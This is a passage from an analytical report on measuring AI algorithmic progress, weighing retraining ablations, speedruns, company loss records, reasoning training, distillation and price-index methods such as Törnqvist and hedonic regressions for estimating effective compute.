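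Adding the improvements in sequence avoids the error. If A comes first, its gain is 10/9 and B's is 9/4, which multiply to exactly 2.5. But A's gain would be 2 instead of 1.11 if it came last. Taking the geometric mean over the two orders gives 1.49 for A and 1.68 for B, which still multiply to 2.5. The Fisher index averages over two baskets in the same way.

An index should therefore compare complete recipes and use component gains only to explain the total. Multiplying the published component gains would overstate progress by 2.7× in the LSTM comparison, and inventors' inflated claims would add to the error.

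It is less certain how far the combined gain falls short of the product of the component gains. The 1.33× comes from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to many runs, while the component gains come from single models. When they also used individual training runs for the combined change, the four components together gave 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

In another experiment, reported in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues added improvements to an older design and found almost no interaction between them. They used models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. On the smaller model, layer normalization gave a gain of 1.84×, rotary encoding 1.87× and FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer, 1.06×. The product of these gains is 3.65×, and the measured gain from all three together was 3.48×. On the larger model, the product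 was 1.92× and the combined gain 1.80×. No single correction for interaction would fit both studies.

The same experiment tested two attention variants that save memory or computation on long texts. Both made the small model less efficient, with gains of 0.67× and 0.52×, and slightly reduced the larger model's efficiency, with gains of 0.93× and 0.96×. The last two figures are suspect because both variants finished with a lower loss than the larger baseline, which by the paper's definition means a gain of at least 1×. Sanderson and colleagues also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size model needs. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, so early comparisons can mislead.

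### Reconstructing the gain from 2012 to 2023

For their scaling experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. In the first version of the results, which Forethought summarizes, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from about 6× at 1e15 FLOP to 28× at 1e17 FLOP.

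The four component changes hardly affected the scaling exponent, which was 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat the modern version's advantage as constant. However, even this small difference in exponents would matter over a long extrapolation because, if it is real, the advantage doubles between 1e15 and 1.3e22 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that grows with scale, from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at similar rates, with about 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. Gundlach and colleagues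 calculated the difference between these rules with the loss formula from the Chinchilla work, without retraining models. The rules perform about equally well at 1e20 FLOP, but at 1.3e22 FLOP the older rule takes 3.7 times as much compute to match the newer one.

The reconstructed total for 2023, at a budget of 1.3e22 FLOP, has three factors:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

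The factors are rounded. The factor of 2.6 is roughly the 1.33× from the four components multiplied by the 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues took from another source. So 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from two changes whose value depends on how much compute a developer has.

The trend that Ho and colleagues found in past models implies 22,000× over the same period, which is 6.5 times as much. The yearly rates are closer, at 2.1× against 2.8×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements could explain the difference. An error in the exponents could also explain it, since the sensitivity range for their total includes 22,000×. The experiment therefore offers a different explanation of where the earlier total came from, without refuting the total itself.

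Progress looks far slower at the scale of the ablations. Gundlach and colleagues multiply their 7.9× by estimates from other work (2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenization) and get 76×. Even that could be too high, since they had shown that separate gains may not multiply.

The figure of 3,360× depends on extrapolating far beyond the data. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the Transformer runs used between about 6e14 and 2e17 FLOP, a 330-fold range. The 2023 budget is 65,000 times larger than the biggest of these runs. On a logarithmic scale, the extrapolation is almost twice as long as the range of the data.

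The LSTM curve is the less reliable of the two. Researchers have spent years studying how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs and say that better settings might improve the LSTM's slope. They found that a second layer and dropout, a common technique for LSTMs, made the results worse. A rough outside check comes from Sanderson and colleagues, who estimate from published translation results that the first Transformers were 20 to 50 times as efficient as their best rivals. The first version of the scaling curves gave about 91× at the compute of that time. The tasks differ, so the estimates need not agree, but the comparison gives some reason to think that the LSTM curve understates how well LSTMs can perform.

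### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues held the training data fixed, because pretraining loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data. A model best predicts the kind of text it has seen most. A model trained on educational pages will have a lower loss on such pages than a model trained on online arguments, but a higher loss on arguments, so the ranking depends on the test text. Testing each model on text from its own data set doesn't solve this, because some text is easier to predict, and training on repeated boilerplate would produce a poor model with a very low loss.

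An experiment published in September 2026 used benchmark scores instead. The researchers took one public model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a model on every combination of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest data set was OpenWebText, which contains pages linked on Reddit, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection from the whole web. The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They ran the full grid at about 3e18 FLOP and traced scaling curves up to 1e19 FLOP.

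At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data brought a gain of 12.0×, and six years of better model recipes brought 3.7×. A direct comparison of the 2019 model and data with the 2025 model and data showed a combined gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to 15× over six years. That is little more than the gain from data alone, and far less than the 44× that the two gains would give if they multiplied.

The researchers nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variance in scores across the grid. Independence in test scores doesn't automatically carry over to compute, because a given gain in points corresponds to a fixed multiple of compute only if every combination's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope. The grid also had just one training run per combination, so noise could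 hide some interaction.

The share of progress attributed to data rather than models depends heavily on the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the ten tests reward knowledge of ordinary English prose. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test. The NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2 at 1e19 FLOP, although it had a lower loss on the same educational text.

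"Data" also covers both better text and better use of it. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to match GPT-2 with newer data. For the smallest version he needed fewer than 10 billion tokens, about a tenth of the perhaps 100 billion used for the original, but OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same small collection about ten times over. Gundlach guesses that with a data set of fixed size, better text was worth only 2× to 4×. A large comparison by Li and colleagues (2024), cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, is compatible with that guess. Most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other at 1e20 to 1e22 FLOP, though Li and colleagues claimed a tenfold gain for their own data set.

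Data is still the largest factor in a rough breakdown of how the cost of matching GPT-2 fell. Karpathy's later project, nanochat, matches it for $73, about a 600th of the original cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this reduction combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from data. The four numbers multiply to 600 because their author chose them to, so they only show that such a split is plausible.

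### Public speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The data and the target stay fixed and entrants publish their code, so the contest works as a series of retraining experiments. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that series of records, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

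Over 22 months, that is 6.5× a year. But many of the ideas were older than the contest. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that entrants took straight from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work and 1.6 to new inventions. Hans Gundlach treats the whole gain as progress since GPT-2 came out in 2019, which gives about 1.6× a year. An index needs a similar rule for dating improvements. If it dated them by when they were added to a particular training program, it would mostly measure that program's adoption of existing ideas.

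Gundlach estimates that nearly all the time saved came from using fewer operations. Faster software contributed only about 1.1×, partly because the code was already well optimized at the start. Adding a factor of ten for better data would raise the rate to about 2.2× a year.

The speedrun's average rate implies a gain of 6.8× for 2019 to 2023, while the controlled experiments by Gundlach and colleagues predict only 2.85×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only on small models, that entrants have over-optimized for this one target, and that the experiments missed some real innovations.

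In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic spent two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, they had cut the number of training steps from 2,990, the best human result, to 2,930. This 2% saving is small for that much effort, but researchers could use agents in the same way to tune old methods as thoroughly as new ones, which would address the problem of weak baselines that Wen and colleagues found.

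### What small models reveal about large ones

A small experiment can show whether a gain exists at the scales tested, whether it changes across that range, and whether two improvements overlap. It can't reveal a gain that begins only at a larger scale, and a large gain in a small model may not carry over to a frontier run. Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. But the combined improvements that Sanderson and colleagues tested lost almost half their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size.

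The few larger experiments show that a constant borrowed from small ones can be far off. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) estimates a gain of 7× for mixture-of-experts models at 1e22 FLOP. It fitted a formula to designs with gains below 6×, and the formula predicted the gains of more efficient designs with good accuracy. Replacing the borrowed 2× with 7× would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360× to about 11,800×, although such designs came too late to count towards progress up to 2023.

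Gains from data filtering may instead shrink with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens from the web with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2% of the text. Most of the filters helped a model of 15 million parameters. Models of 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample if training passed over it enough times. Mohri and colleagues predict that for a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered data could become the better choice at about 1e30 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of a 1e26 FLOP run. Filtering could therefore still help today's largest models, but the 12.0× gain measured at 1e19 FLOP is a poor estimate of how much.

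Some improvements show little gain in small runs because their purpose is to make large ones possible. Methods that keep training stable or save memory on long texts may have a measured gain close to 1× on a model that would have trained successfully without them. FlashAttention had a gain of 1.0× in FLOP on the larger model that Sanderson and colleagues trained, but it cut the training time from 484 minutes to 320. A frontier run without such methods might fail or take too long to be practical, and no efficiency gain measured in FLOP would show this.

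Researchers could shorten the extrapolation without a frontier budget. At a realistic 4e14 operations a second, a Transformer run of 1e21 FLOP takes about 700 hours on one H100 and costs roughly $2,400 at Hans Gundlach's quoted rental price of $3.44 an hour. An LSTM would take longer because it processes tokens one after another, and fair tuning would require many more runs. But on a log scale, a comparison at 1e21 FLOP would cover more than three-quarters of the distance from the largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained to the 2023 compute budget they extrapolated to.

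## Substitution between pretraining and other ways to gain capability

Most of the retraining experiments compare pretraining methods and use loss to decide when two models are equally good. Loss is a natural measure of pretraining alone, because it is the error that pretraining reduces and nothing a developer does to the model afterwards changes it. But developers can also make a model more capable through reinforcement learning, by training it on another model's outputs, or by letting it compute for longer before it answers. An index built on loss leaves out all three methods, which developers have relied on heavily since 2024.

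### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI tested 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on the same held-out sample of its code, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and the first model to produce major new results in mathematics had about 0.76. At those losses, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

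Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, date the bend in this record to February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before then and by about 0.156 per year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They plotted a newer internal OpenAI model but left it out of the fit. Other ways of fitting the trend make the later decline four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

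Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, and that GPT-5.5 is close to GPT-4.5. So loss rose between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2. The chart tracks the base models that OpenAI chose to release, and a company may release a smaller base model because it is cheaper to run. If GPT-5.2's base model needed less compute than GPT-4 to reach the same loss, methods improved during those years and the chart doesn't show it.

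There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that fits 3% more text into each token raises the loss per token by about 3% for an equally good model. With a scaling exponent of 0.05 and no floor, that increase in loss is equivalent to dividing compute by 1.8. OpenAI also concedes that its held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. He objects, among other things, that recent models train on more code, so they would do better on a code test even if they had improved little elsewhere.

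A test on other models makes this last objection less worrying. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 publicly available models on code, web text and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly affected the results. But OpenAI's mix of training data may have changed more than these developers' did.

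### Converting loss into effective compute

To turn a fall in loss into growth in effective compute, we ask how much more compute the reference algorithm would have needed to produce the same fall. With the scaling law L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), the answer for a fall from L₁ to L₂ is

growth in effective compute = [(L₁ − L∞) ÷ (L₂ − L∞)]^(1/α)

The constant A cancels, but the formula still depends on the floor L∞ and the exponent α, and OpenAI has published neither for its code sample. The table applies the formula to one year at each of METR's two rates, starting from a loss of 0.90.

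| Assumed floor | Assumed exponent | Loss falls by 0.022 | Loss falls by 0.156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.6× | 45× |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.3× | 6.7× |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.8× | 140× |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5× | 27× |

The same 0.156 fall in loss could mean a 7-fold or a 140-fold increase in effective compute, depending on the floor and exponent assumed for the scaling curve. A higher floor implies a larger increase, because the same fall is then a larger share of the loss that can still be removed. A higher exponent implies a smaller increase, because loss then falls faster as compute grows. Curves fitted with a higher floor usually have a higher exponent, so the two effects tend to offset each other, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

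The estimated acceleration depends much less on the conversion's assumptions, because the exponent also cancels when we compare the logarithms of the two growth factors. By this measure, effective compute grew 7.7 times as fast after the bend if there is no floor, and 8.7 times as fast with a floor of 0.5. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that something sped up, though we can infer very little from it about how fast effective compute is now growing.

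The formula also ignores how a developer divides compute between model size and data, which *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats as the core of the subject. If a company trains an unusually small model on a lot of data to save on running costs, the model's loss will be higher than the curve predicts for its compute, and the conversion would count that as worse pretraining.

The efficiency gain is the growth in effective compute divided by the growth in actual training compute, which is why Raschka wanted to see FLOP on the chart. If effective compute grew 27-fold and OpenAI used ten times as many FLOP, the efficiency gain was 2.7-fold. If it used the same number of FLOP, the gain was 27-fold.

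### A backlog of delayed research

The bend in February 2026 might mean that research has sped up, perhaps because AI now does some of it. gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, and then trained larger models with computing capacity it had not been using for pretraining.

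The timing fits this explanation, since gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining run behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three or four months. gw considers this the leading explanation but doesn't claim it is definitely what happened.

Anthropic's loss record, which Kaplan published in December 2026, gives the backlog account some support. Anthropic measured loss on its own data, so only the shape of its curve can be compared with OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. We would expect this difference if OpenAI was catching up on missed progress, whereas a general speed-up in research should have produced a similar bend at both companies.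 The milder bend at Anthropic is still compatible with some real acceleration.

The explanations lead to very different forecasts. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. If the backlog explanation is right, that average predicts future progress better than the slope since February. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at METR's recent rate and about 20 months at the average rate.

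### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan's reply also shows how much the loss metric leaves out. Anthropic scored several models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and listed the scores alongside the models' losses. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the figures, and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives the same ones. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores.

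| Model | Loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The two sets of scores agree to within about 2 points, so the pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's private version of the index.

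The loss fell by 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3, while the score rose by 22 points. With an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, that drop in loss corresponds to a 4.5% rise in effective compute. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points lower than o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

Price statisticians call this substitution bias. In the coffee and tea example, the household switched to tea when coffee became relatively expensive. Similarly, after GPT-4o, OpenAI found that a dollar spent on reinforcement learning added more capability than another dollar spent on pretraining, so it switched. A loss index misses the gains from this switch because it covers only pretraining, like a price index that covers only coffee. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI observed that chain-of-thought reasoning, the writing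 out of intermediate steps that made o1 and o3 better, does not reduce a model's loss.

The bias can also make loss exaggerate a change. Capability indices show no bend in early 2026 to match the one in loss, according to a METR note that Techkoll summarises. Epoch AI's figures support this. Its top score rose from 155 in December 2025 to 166 in September 2026, or about 14 points a year, the same as its long-run trend for reasoning models. So an index based on loss would place OpenAI's acceleration in 2026, while one based on capability would place it in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

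METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that how much of OpenAI's models' capability comes from this skill rather than from a better base model has varied over time. They present this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than METR's reports. If they are right, slower gains from reasoning in 2026 may have offset faster gains from pretraining.

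### Reasoning training measured in pretraining compute

An index can include reinforcement learning by estimating how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect. Ho and Arden Berg took this approach in Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold gain from the first reasoning models.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points to the index. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points, which is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(15.5/15), or 11×, close to Ho and Berg's figure. The slope from Meta's Llama models, about 10 points for a tenfold increase, would instead give 35×. For o3, the two slopes give 29× and 160×. The estimates differ this much because the slope is in the exponent.

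GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, so its 10-point lead over GPT-4o should come mostly from pretraining. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, that lead is equivalent to 4.6× more compute. But the difference in loss is equivalent to only 1.9× more, assuming loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. At least one of the two conversions is therefore wrong, even for models that differ mainly in pretraining.

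The 11× and 29× are also open to a conceptual objection. They measure how much compute it would have taken to reach o1's or o3's level by pretraining alone, which no company would have done once it had a method that needed less. The Laspeyres index has the same flaw because it ignores substitution. So although a loss index understates how far developers have advanced, an index in pretraining equivalents overstates the resources they put in. The overstatement hardly matters to a forecaster who wants to predict capability, but it would badly distort an economist's estimate of the resources that AI developers use.

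Epoch AI finds that reasoning training brought an immediate rise in scores and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. On the capability index, the best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both changes. If so, Anthropic's steeper trend is not evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

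Ivanov's study of 19 publicly available reasoning models measures the continuing contribution. Ivanov fitted

capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

and found that c was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). In other words, a model released a year later, on a base with the same loss, scored 6.9 points higher. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year altogether, so about half of the progress had nothing to do with loss. At 15 points for a tenfold increase in compute, 6.9 points a year is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 2.9 every year.

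The models span only 18 months and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The fit is good (R² = 0.90), but Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' private models. One reason for doubt is that developers of public models can train them on the outputs of better private ones, which would raise the public models' scores without any advance in reinforcement learning.

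### Distillation

Leaving out the teacher's compute makes a distilled model look more efficient than it is. The omission distorts loss-based estimates of efficiency gains only if the developer adds the teacher's text to the pretraining data. If the developer uses the text after pretraining, for example by training the student to imitate the teacher's written-out reasoning, the student's benchmark score rises but the base model's loss stays the same.

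How much of the teacher's compute is counted makes a large difference. Suppose a teacher took 1e25 FLOP to train. A student takes 3e23 FLOP to train, plus 2e23 FLOP for the teacher to generate its training text, and performs as well as a model trained with the reference algorithm on 3e24 FLOP.

| Compute counted for the student | Total | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 3e23 | 10× |
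| Plus the teacher's writing | 5e23 | 6× |
| Plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.5e24 | 2× |
| Plus all of the teacher's training | 1.05e25 | 0.3× |

A fair account should include at least the second row, since the developer had to pay for that writing to make this student. The third row treats the teacher as equipment and spreads its cost over ten students, much as Nordhaus converted a computer's purchase price into an hourly cost. The third row is better when a company trains a teacher mainly to distil it. If the teacher would have existed anyway, the second row is closer to what the student added to the company's costs.

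Outsiders can rarely tell which row applies, but some developers make it easier. Microsoft AI (2026) used no text from language models in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1, and tried to remove AI-written material from the data it collected. A model like this is much more useful for estimating a pretraining efficiency gain than one whose data may include a rival's outputs. The filtering cannot be perfect, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text.

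### Extra computation at answer time

A reasoning model's score also depends on how long it is allowed to compute before answering, so the same trained model can have several scores. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that spend more computation on each answer. On Epoch AI's index, o3-pro scored 0.5 points higher than o3, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 1.8 points higher than GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.5. At 15 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a 3-point gain corresponds to a 1.6× increase. The differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each score, but the Pro version scored higher in all three pairs.

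The effect is larger between a model that reasons at length and one that answers directly. In July 2025, Alibaba released a reasoning version and a direct-answer version of its Qwen3-235B-A22B model, which scored 144.8 and 139.0 respectively. The 5.8-point difference is equivalent to about 2.4× in pretraining compute and reflects both different training and longer answers. Separating these two effects would require testing the reasoning version at several limits on answer length.

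Answer-time compute is hard to add to training compute because a model is trained once but uses more compute with every answer. Suppose a model took 1e25 FLOP to train and uses 1e15 FLOP for a short answer and 1e16 for a long one. For a million questions, the long answers use an extra 9e21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the training run. For a billion questions, they use an extra 9e24, almost as much as the training run. The exchange rate between the two therefore depends on how much people use the model, and someone who wants to solve a single hard problem can gain a lot of capability with very little extra compute relative to training. A single index of effective compute has to be calculated at a constant, stated answer-time budget.

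### Weighting each input by its share of cost

Price statisticians deal with substitution by updating the weights in their indexes. An effective compute index can do the same by using a Törnqvist index with amounts of each input, such as pretraining compute or reinforcement learning compute, in place of prices. Each input's weight is its average share of total cost in the two periods being compared.

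To test this, suppose capability depends on pretraining P and reinforcement learning R through the combined input X = (√P + √R)², the formula used for the household's taste for coffee and tea. Either input can partly replace the other, and doubling both doubles X. A unit of pretraining always costs $1 million. A unit of reinforcement learning costs $3 million in year 0 and $1 million in year 1, because the company has learned to write and grade practice tasks automatically. Each year the company chooses the cheapest mix.

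| | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, units | 9 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning, units | 1 | 16 |
| Total cost | $12 million | $32 million |
| Pretraining's share of cost | 75% | 50% |
| Combined input X | 16 | 64 |

The true growth is 64 ÷ 16 = 4. An index of pretraining alone gives 16 ÷ 9 = 1.78. Weighting by the year 0 shares in both years gives 3.08, since it puts too little weight on the input that grew most. The Törnqvist index puts a weight of 62.5% on pretraining and 37.5% on reinforcement learning:

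0.625 × ln(16/9) + 0.375 × ln(16) = 1.40

and e^1.40 is 4.05, almost exactly right. The calculation used only amounts and costs, without the formula for X. That is the attraction of the method, because nobody knows the real formula.

Cost shares show how much each input matters because a company that minimises its costs buys each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount of capability. The price of an input is then proportional to the capability that one more unit of it adds. If doubling all inputs doubles capability, an input's share of total cost equals the percentage by which capability rises when that input rises by 1%.

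This requires the company to know roughly what each input contributes, to be free to adjust all of them, and to pay prices that reflect what the inputs are worth elsewhere. A developer that gets chips from an investor or designs its own may have no such price. The index also measures only inputs, so if a better algorithm makes reinforcement learning twice as effective per FLOP, the index needs a separate efficiency gain for that input.

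### A test on DeepSeek's models

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough to try the method on a real case. By its account, training DeepSeek-V3 took about $5.58 million of chip time at rental prices, of which only $10,000 or so was post-training. To make the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek took V3's base and spent about $294,000 on post-training. Pretraining stayed the same and spending on post-training rose 29-fold, while its share of cost went from 0.2% to 5%. The Törnqvist index gives

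0.026 × ln(29.4) = 0.088

so total input rose by about 9%. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. At 15 points for a tenfold increase in compute, that gain of 6.6 points is equivalent to 2.8 times as much pretraining, which would have cost DeepSeek another $10 million.

The method misses nearly all of the gain here because its main assumption, that a company has already found the cheapest mix of pretraining and reasoning training, fails. The money DeepSeek spent on reasoning training bought about 34 times as much capability as it would have bought in pretraining. At the cheapest mix, DeepSeek would already have shifted money into reasoning training until that gap closed, but it had not yet done so because the technique was new. One could instead call the unexplained part an efficiency gain from better methods, but then the cost weights contribute almost nothing, and the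 number that matters comes from the capability scale.

The 34-fold figure overstates the advantage. R1 writes much longer answers than V3, so its users pay for part of the improvement, and the figures leave out staff, failed experiments and the cost of preparing data. Even if the true advantage was only a third as large, the spending shares would have been a very poor guide to what reasoning training could do.

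Cost shares should become more informative as developers move money to whatever works best. Reinforcement learning now takes a much larger part of some training budgets than it did for R1, but few developers publish the split. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but not how much of that went to pretraining. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does include a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. However, an index weighted by compute alone would give reinforcement learning too little weight, because developers also often pay experts to write the practice tasks it needs.

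### When the inputs need each other

The formula for X allowed reinforcement learning to replace pretraining. In practice, reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining, since a model can only learn from tasks that it sometimes gets right. This makes the two complements, meaning that each raises the value of the other. Microsoft AI prepared its base model for reinforcement learning by adding a stage after pretraining that concentrates on science, mathematics and code.

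Complements distort the index only when a company lets one get ahead of the other. In the extreme case, X = min(P, R), each unit of one input is useless without a unit of the other. Suppose that both inputs cost the same and a company starts with 10 units of each. It raises reinforcement learning to 40 units, but its next base model is late, so pretraining stays at 10.

| | P | R | True growth in X | Törnqvist index |
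|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step: more reinforcement learning | 10 | 40 | 1× | 2.46× |
| Second step: new base model | 40 | 40 | 4× | 1.62× |
| Both steps | 40 | 40 | 4× | 4× |

The total is right, but the index puts most of the growth in the wrong year. It also attributes 65% of the progress (in logarithms) to reinforcement learning, and would have attributed 65% to pretraining if the base model had come first. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Mowshowitz infers from the loss record that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. An annual index would be unreliable over such a period, and comparing 2023 with 2026 would be safer.

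Nobody has established how strongly the effect of each input depends on the other. In Ivanov's equation, a year of progress adds the same number of points to a weak base model as to a strong one. If the inputs were strong complements, the strong base would gain more, and adding a term for loss multiplied by release date would show this. With only 19 models, the estimate would be very uncertain. A better test would be to apply several amounts of the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses. This would also directly measure what each input contributes, so the index would no longer need cost shares as weights.

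## Evidence from the prices of AI services

Developers rarely publish what they spend on training a model, but they do publish what they charge for using it. Most sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive its answer. The customer pays by the token, usually at a higher rate for text the model writes than for text the customer sends. Economists now have thousands of prices from these lists, enough to seriously try hedonic methods on AI. Estimating efficiency gains from these prices takes further steps, because prices also depend on chip costs, profit margins and the length of answers.

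### A hedonic index of posted prices

Zhu assembled 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Nearly all came from copies of pricing pages in the Internet Archive. Each price is for a mix of three input tokens to one output token.

To measure quality, Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability number per model, using much the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten benchmarks serve as anchors that link the periods before and after mid-2024, because models from both periods have scores on them. Zhu fitted these anchors first and then placed everything else on the scale they defined.

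The index comes from a time-dummy regression of log prices on capability, where the coefficient β is the rise in log price for each standard deviation of capability. Zhu ran this regression on rolling 13-month windows, kept only the change between the last two months of each window, and chained those changes. The rolling windows let β change over time, and β roughly halved over the period.

From January 2025 to July 2026 the index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89). A matched-model index of the same market fell by 7% a year (0.07 in logarithms).

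In the regression, the whole decline came from better models selling at similar prices. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs. Their average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations over the 18 months, which was worth 0.58 a year at the regression's estimated price for capability. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives a change of −0.51 a year.

### Improvements that arrive with new models

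As with microprocessors, a matched-model index captures the improvement from a new model only if sellers cut the prices of older ones, and AI developers seldom do. *The Price of Progress* found only one proprietary model in its data whose token price changed.

In September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data, Zhu's index fell by 0.23 in logs. Models on sale in both August and September raised it by only 0.001. September 2025 and February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini arrived, account for half of the index's total decline.

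With so few steps, the yearly rate depends on which months the window includes. Starting the window one month later, after the February drop, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall (it changed by +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28).

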